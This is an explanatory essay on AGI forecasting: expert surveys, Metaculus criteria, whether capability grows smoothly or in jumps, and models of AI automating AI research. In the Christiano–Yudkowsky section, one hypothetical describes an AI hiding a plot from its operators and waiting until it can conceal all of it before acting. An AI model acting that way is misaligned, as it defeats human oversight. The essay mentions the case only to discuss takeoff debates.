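AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It randomly assigns each respondent one of two questions about human-level AI. Some estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that for any occupation "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

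A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do the surgeon's job. The same is true of any other occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. It might come earlier, because many of the tasks people do aren't part of anyone's job.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers' combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation of labor a 50% chance only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 and 2037. The 2116 date combines 774 responses, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so a few unusual answers can't explain it.

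AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the survey forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. The gap between the two dates was 56 years, down from 69 in 2023 and about 104 in 2022. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is still so large, but thinks differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute.

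The word "occupation" may make people picture a nurse or a plumber, whose work involves bodies, buildings and other people. "Every task" may make them think of the kind of test AI keeps getting better at. If so, the respondents were reacting to the two descriptions more than they were estimating when each event would happen.

Respondents to the December 2024 survey also seem to have overlooked what "every task" includes. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites another of their answers in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, which is 12 years after the date they forecast for machines that could do every task.

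AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. This could make both dates wrong, but it doesn't explain the gap between them, because the same kind of people answered both questions.

Some of the gap may come from how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose 49 of 100 respondents are certain the date is 2040 and 51 are certain it is 2140. The average probability stays at 49% for a century, so the 50% date is 2140. If two of the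 51 switched to 2040, the 50% date would move to 2040 too. Real answers are less extreme, but when people disagree widely, a small change in opinion can still move the combined date a long way.

Even with the definition fixed, the forecast can depend on whether researchers name the year when the chance of AGI reaches 50% or give the chance of AGI by a particular year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, estimates that such differences in framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years.

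The review attributes the later date for full automation partly to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when the machines could be built, so slow adoption shouldn't have affected the answers. The review also uses HLMI in one place to mean outperforming people at every task, and in another to mean doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower standard from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. If specialists can confuse the two, an adviser who quotes "the AGI date" from a survey can easily do so too.

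### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus uses lists of tests to try to avoid arguments about what AGI means. It has one question about the "first weakly general AI system" and another about the "first general AI system". Each question has four tests, which a single unified system has to pass. Developers can't combine separate programs made for each test.

| Question | What the system must do | Has AI done it? |
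|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Unclear, since the organisers last held that contest in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a hard version of the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
| Weakly general | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The score, easily; the limit on training data, probably not |
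| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Not established |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to catch it out | Not established |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic parts | Not established |
| General | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | The average, yes; every subject, unclear |
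| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

These criteria are much clearer than "human-level", but they can still give the wrong result. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which could make it fail the mathematics test even with a high score. In 2024, researchers who rechecked the 57-subject exam found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so a model could lose marks for correct answers.

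Both questions were still open in late July 2026. The median forecast for the weakly general system, based on about 1,800 forecasters, was then August 2028. In August 2025 it had been April 2027, so it moved 16 months later in 11 months, even though AI was improving quickly. On the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, the best score Todd reports rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

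The median for the general system moved earlier instead. Sarma and colleagues report that it went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and by late July it was October 2032. A single change of mood about AI is therefore unlikely to explain both movements.

One possible reason is that the criteria require someone to run the tests and announce the results, and no AI company has much to gain from training its best model on a video game from 1984. As models get further ahead of the other three requirements, the date depends more on whether anyone tries to meet the fourth. We can't tell from the medians alone whether forecasters were thinking this way.

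Sarma and colleagues argue that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI because its questions need narrow criteria to be resolvable, and that this probably makes its forecast dates earlier. Their argument is fair for the exam requirements but not for the model car requirement, because most cognitive definitions don't require physical skills. AI could meet those definitions while the general-system question stayed open.

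### A panel's date and its condition

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey about AGI conducted between 20 April and 11 May. The respondents came from the institute's standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

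The word "every" makes this definition demanding, because the last occupation sets the date. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of surpassing the professionals in each by a certain year. If those chances were independent, the chance that it had surpassed them in all 100 would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Progress in one occupation usually helps in others, so the true figure would be higher. But a forecaster who is almost sure about each occupation can still reasonably doubt that AI will have mastered them all.

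The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People who quote 2050 without the condition make AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. For someone who held both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Their unconditional 50% date would come later, when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5/0.8). This is a rough estimate, since the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

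The Forecasting Research Institute's method can also change what a number means. Its report *Introducing LEAP* first presented a forecast about the panel's opinions as the probability of an event. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge, by 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that AI wouldn't follow that scenario, but who expected 23% of the panel to judge that it had, could have given the same answer.

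### Dates that moved while the definition stayed put

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates considerably without changing the wording of its definition. Its main milestone has been the automated coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Three months later the dates moved earlier, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the dates became only slightly earlier, though the team felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

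The November 2026 update changed the forecasts much more. According to thezvi, every forecaster on the team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows progress much. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median at about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

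The team's biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Zvi Mowshowitz considered the same evidence and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Within a year, the project's dates moved several years in one direction because of a new model and several years in the other because of new evidence. Careful definitions made it possible to see these changes but couldn't prevent them.

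### Wording or real disagreement?

The table gives the latest date for each definition. Unless it says otherwise, the date is when the chance reaches 50%.

| Definition | Date | Condition | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption | AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 |
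| Full automation of labour: machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | Concerns what is possible, not what firms adopt | AI researchers in the same survey |
| Weakly general AI: four tests, including SAT mathematics and an Atari game | August 2028 | Someone tests the system and announces it | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 |
| General AI: four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a model car | October 2032 | Someone tests the system and announces it | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 |
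| AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 | None stated with the date | Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | AI Futures Project forecasters, November 2026 |
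| TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Presumably no substantial deliberate slowdown | AI Futures Project forecasters, November 2026 |

The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates must come mainly from wording, because similar people answered both questions at the same time. The Metaculus medians are about four years apart, but the tests in those questions do differ in difficulty, so a careful forecaster should give different dates.

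Wording explains much less of the difference between the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute panel and the AI Futures Project. The project's TED-AI must match top experts, a higher standard than the panel's 90th percentile, but only at "virtually all" tasks rather than in every occupation. Those details might shift a forecast by a few years. They can't easily explain the gap between the project's roughly even chance before 2028 and the panel's median of 2050, especially as the project expects a superhuman AI researcher to speed up all later progress.

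The panel answered six months before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since. But Kokotajlo already expected an automated coder by mid-2028 when the panel answered, so most of the difference seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

People also disagree when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report on its panel, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts. The panel also forecast a concrete outcome, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it 30%.

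Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 specific enough to be proved true or false, then gave it about a 6% chance. The disagreement remained after the definition was clarified, and it was easier to see.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* describes two surveys from August 2026, in which 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff know more about the technology, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may gain financially if it succeeds.

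People given the same short definition of AGI may still have different events in mind. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and more than half thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but researchers who disagree this much about the present must either interpret "wide range" differently or disagree about what today's models can do.

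Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They recommend distinguishing between the dates when a capability first exists, when firms widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

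The surveys differ in their respondents, timing and questions, so no single percentage can show how much of the spread comes from wording and how much from disagreement. A better test would give one group several definitions and ask each person to explain any gaps between their own dates. For example, a researcher who gave 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation would have to explain the difference.

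### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can learn from more concrete targets, as Todd's October 2026 review shows. He compared about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
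| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. His own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also prove too high. He scored himself, and some of his earlier predictions were informal, but anyone can check the numbers.

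He could also identify his mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated equal gains in benchmark points as equal progress. On a trend that grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both scores double.

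Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so forecast dates for AGI are not necessarily too late. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will meet definitions of AGI that depend on whole occupations, and a better guide for definitions based on cognitive tests.

*AI 2027* shows how concrete targets can test part of a forecast before the main event is due. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, and cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it predicted overall. That is a reason to take its later dates more seriously, though predicting revenue doesn't prove that its writers can predict superintelligence.

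By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both of his mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate. Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts in the same way. Shane Legg's forecast of minimal AGI before 2028 will come due fairly soon, but judges may disagree about whether he was right. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 will have no such chance to correct their mistakes for decades unless they also make shorter-term forecasts.

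## Whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps

AGI would be easy to date if it came as a sudden jump in ability. If the best system failed at most office work in March and could do nearly all of it in April, most definitions would give about the same date. If ability rises steadily, forecasters have to choose how much ability counts as AGI, and different people will choose different levels.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

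AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a trend had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) calls a discontinuity large if at least a century of progress came at once, and calls it robust if the new point clearly departs from the old trend.

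The researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 53 others caused smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. But they had chosen technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

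Some jumps mattered very little. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. Penicillin, on the other hand, caused no jump in the figures for US syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked, though a much more unpleasant one.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes gradually gained speed and range. In 1919, when one first flew the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because faster planes couldn't affect it until they had enough range to make the trip.

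A similar jump came in 1957, when intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks people could have predicted it, because anyone following rockets could have seen that they were improving faster than planes and would soon be able to reach another continent.

The study also covers chess ratings and image recognition errors, two trends in AI. Neither had a discontinuity of even ten years, but two trends are too few to support a general conclusion about AI.

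### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument about sudden progress in AI to a 2008 blog debate. The economist Robin Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disagreed.

Paul Christiano made a new case for gradual change in 2018. A worse version of a technology is easier to build, so he expected a slightly worse system to come before AGI and have almost as large an effect. He predicted that the world economy would double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrived, so the change he called "slow" didn't mean that AI would take longer to matter.

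Christiano thought the best argument against him was that humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees, although the two species are closely related. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skills such as doing science, while developers try to make every version of an AI system useful.

In his 2021 answer, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but did not accept that their effects would be proportional to their abilities. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first critical nuclear pile, they had an almost critical one that produced hardly any power. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of a plot from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it might act. The two men could therefore agree that ability would rise smoothly and still disagree about whether its effects would be sudden.

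In early 2022 they gave odds on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Since Yudkowsky thought it at least twice as likely, a gold medal would be worth at least one bit of evidence in his favour:

log₂(16/8) = 1

AI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, though they all failed the hardest problem and it was unclear whether they had met the exact terms. The result suggests that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because fast progress can also be smooth. Christiano now expects much faster progress as AI begins to automate AI research.

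### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores alone could not predict such an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. Models score no better than chance on these until they reach a certain size, and larger ones do much better.

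Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might come from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p scores p¹⁰. That is 0.1% when p is 50%, 3% when p is 70%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. The score therefore hardly moves for a long time, even if the model gets steadily better at digits.

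The choice of scoring still matters for newer models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 business questions. With partial credit, the average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4. When only complete answers counted, it more than tripled, from 13.2% to 47.6%. A person who can fill in what is missing may care more about the partial-credit score, but the complete-answer score is closer to what a firm needs if it wants to use the answers unchecked.

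*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth scores can mislead too. On a multiple-choice question, the Brier score can add up the squared errors for all the options. Suppose there are four options, each equally likely to be correct. A model that always puts all its confidence in the first option gets an average score of 1.5, and one that always spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model seems much better, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions.

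*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research that found abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to a tipping point. The researchers concluded that smoother scores don't remove this point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also argues that some tasks, including translation and modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around as on a clock), still show jumps when the scoring is changed.

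Some jumps come from a change in how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people asked them to work step by step. Plotting the scores against model size would have given no reason to expect this.

Schaeffer's argument therefore explains some apparent jumps but probably not all of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that capability keeps improving steadily whichever side is right, so institutions can plan for it. This is reasonable advice about AI in general, but it doesn't help a government that needs to know when AI will gain a particular ability, such as breaking into a power grid.

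Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published a record of its base models' perplexity, another measure of how badly they predict text, and suggested using it to track AI progress. Even if perplexity falls smoothly, forecasters would need to know the perplexity at which each ability they cared about improves sharply.

### What current trends show

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

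AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of ten years or more, and by its method the first reasoning models caused one of about ten months. The record score was 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months, but it took less than three. From o1 in December 2024 to the summer of 2026, no new record beat the previous one by much more than three points.

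A ten-month discontinuity matters more in AI than in shipbuilding, because AI changes so much in a year. The index could also hide a jump in a single ability.

Reasoning models may have mattered more for speeding up progress than for the jump in capability they brought. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that they brought a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as fast on three of four measures. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Grace found a similar pattern in other technologies. Fifteen of the trends she studied had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

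How sudden progress seems also depends on how often companies release models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people found the step to GPT-5 less impressive, possibly because they had seen more models in between. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead then changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

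METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, have grown by a roughly constant factor. Its original paper found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year, but on its early 2026 figures recent models were improving about tenfold a year. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures them on over a hundred software tasks, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The trend therefore can't show whether ability jumps on projects that take weeks, which matter most for replacing workers.

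A smooth curve may also depend on breakthroughs that may not come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models METR's results as the combined effect of better base models and the recent addition of reasoning. In that model, gains from reasoning level off, and exponential growth ends unless researchers make another breakthrough.

Scores on single benchmarks can rise much faster than the index. The best score on the hardest level of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Fourteen months later, Astra solved nearly every problem on a corrected version, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

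Steady progress can produce a rise like this. A common statistical model of test results, similar to the one Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks, gives a system of ability a this chance of solving a problem of difficulty d:

1 / (1 + exp(d − a))

Suppose all the problems are equally hard, and ability starts three units below their difficulty and rises by one unit every two months. Over a year, the score rises from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The score rises fastest in the middle of the year, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

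### A task with a thousand steps

Steady progress can also make a system useful suddenly. The table applies LeCun's formula for compounding errors to tasks of three lengths, again assuming that a single error ruins the task.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a ten-step task, but a model that almost never finished a 1,000-step task would then finish it more than a third of the time.

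This calculation leaves out error correction. If the model noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99% reliability per step would be as good as 99.9%. Firms can also run a task more than once. If a computer can check the finished work, five independent attempts with a 37% chance each will succeed at least once about 90% of the time. But failures often aren't independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time.

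The change also takes longer than the table may suggest. If the error rate per step halves every six months, going from 10% to 90% success on any long task would take a little over two years, because the error rate must fall by a factor of about 22. A task ten times as long would reach the same success rate about 20 months later. "All cognitive tasks" includes both writing an email and running a research project, so on these assumptions AI would pass a series of thresholds over many years, with no single jump at AGI.

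For some tasks, such as breaking a code, partial success is worth almost nothing, because a method that nearly works doesn't let anyone read the messages. In December 2026, Mowshowitz reported that US security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that companies including Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to new encryption. The details were still unclear, but he warned readers to expect AI to gain abilities that nobody had thought to list.

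A broader jump is possible if many tasks depend on the same missing ability. For example, AI that could keep learning on the job might suddenly be able to apply its existing skills in hundreds of occupations. This is probably the strongest argument for a sharp threshold despite smooth progress. But forecasters who expect such a jump should track continual learning directly, because a general capability score could rise smoothly without showing how close AI is to that ability.

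## Whether automating AI research creates a threshold

Smooth progress could also become abrupt if AI began doing most of the research that improves it. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which would lead to an intelligence explosion. His conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because discoveries also get harder to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out whether AI's growing research ability would outweigh this difficulty under different assumptions.

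### More researchers against harder ideas

Let A be the level of AI software. If A doubles, developers can train an equally able model with half the computing. Let R be research effort. In a simple model, A grows at the proportional rate

R^a × A^(−b)

The number a is the return to effort, and b measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If b is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. Companies have made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips.

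Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes

A^(a − b)

Even when AI does all the research, growth speeds up only if a is greater than b. If b = 1 and the first doubling takes a year, then with a = 1.3 each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take less than five years. With a = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and ten take 30 years.

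If the model with a = 1.3 held forever, A would become infinite after a little over five years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. They are more interested in self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human staff, computing or other outside inputs.

AI can also greatly speed up research without starting such an acceleration. With a = 0.7, a sudden tenfold increase in research effort makes progress about five times as fast (10^0.7), but progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Someone who sees the pace double therefore can't tell from that alone whether it will double again.

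### What weakens the loop

Research also needs computing for experiments, and for now it needs people. Suppose AI's work has a weight of s in total research effort, while everything else has a weight of 1 − s and stays fixed. Growth then speeds up only if

s × a > b

With a = 1.3 and b = 1, the weight of AI's work, s, must be at least 77%. If experiments account for half of research effort, s can't rise above 50%, even if AI does all the thinking.

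A company's budget gives a clue to these weights, because if the company spends its money well, each input's share should match its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If that is the weight of all the work AI could take over, *a* would have to be more than three times *b*. But the weights could change as AI labour becomes cheaper, and studies haven't settled how well extra thinking can replace experiments. With twice as many researchers, for example, a laboratory might choose its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them.

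AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low-hanging ones. Progress may come in a spurt and then stall until AI can help with the harder parts.

Another possible limit is that some new methods work only in very large training runs. AI might discover them quickly, but they would be of little use until the company developing it had more chips. However, better AI also brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop.

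### Before AGI or after it

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI could start improving itself without meeting a definition of AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow abilities.

People might still be doing much of the research when such an acceleration began. If a were 2.5 and b were 1, AI would need a weight of only 40%. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

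The acceleration could also come well after AGI, or never. An AGI could replace every human researcher and still be in a loop where a is less than b, or lack enough computing power for experiments. We therefore can't infer the date of this threshold from the date of AGI.

A laboratory could also cross the threshold only temporarily, while AI was improving one part of its software, and fall back below it when that part had little room left to improve. But a narrow acceleration could produce a method that let models learn from far fewer examples, which might then improve all their other abilities.

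### Estimating the strength of the loop

To find out whether the threshold is close, researchers need the ratio of a to b. When software improves at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.

They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how much AI improves as software becomes more efficient. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by around 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort must also grow by a factor of 2.7 over those 6.5 points, or by about 15% for each point.

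Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If it had made no difference in early 2025, the gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, which is below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain may have been smaller. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, and the latest models may have added more per point.

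The result also depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort only tripled, the ratio of a to b is about 2.1, and the required gain falls to about 7% per point. Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold. In a note for METR, two of its authors call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

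### What the companies' figures show

AI companies have published several measures of how much their models contribute to research. The table draws on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its later index of research automation, company documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and an OpenAI chart that Willison describes.

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines of code, whatever their value |
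| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | A good decision is only one part of a project |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | Almost nothing in February 2026, about $600 in late August | Measures cost, which may grow faster than results |

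All four measures rose quickly, so AI is clearly doing more of the work, but they don't show how much faster the research is going. For example, an engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing tools that nobody would have bothered to build before.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a more direct measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder describes AI agents' contributions so far as small, as the apple-picking model would predict once people have taken the easy improvements.

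### METR's estimate for Anthropic

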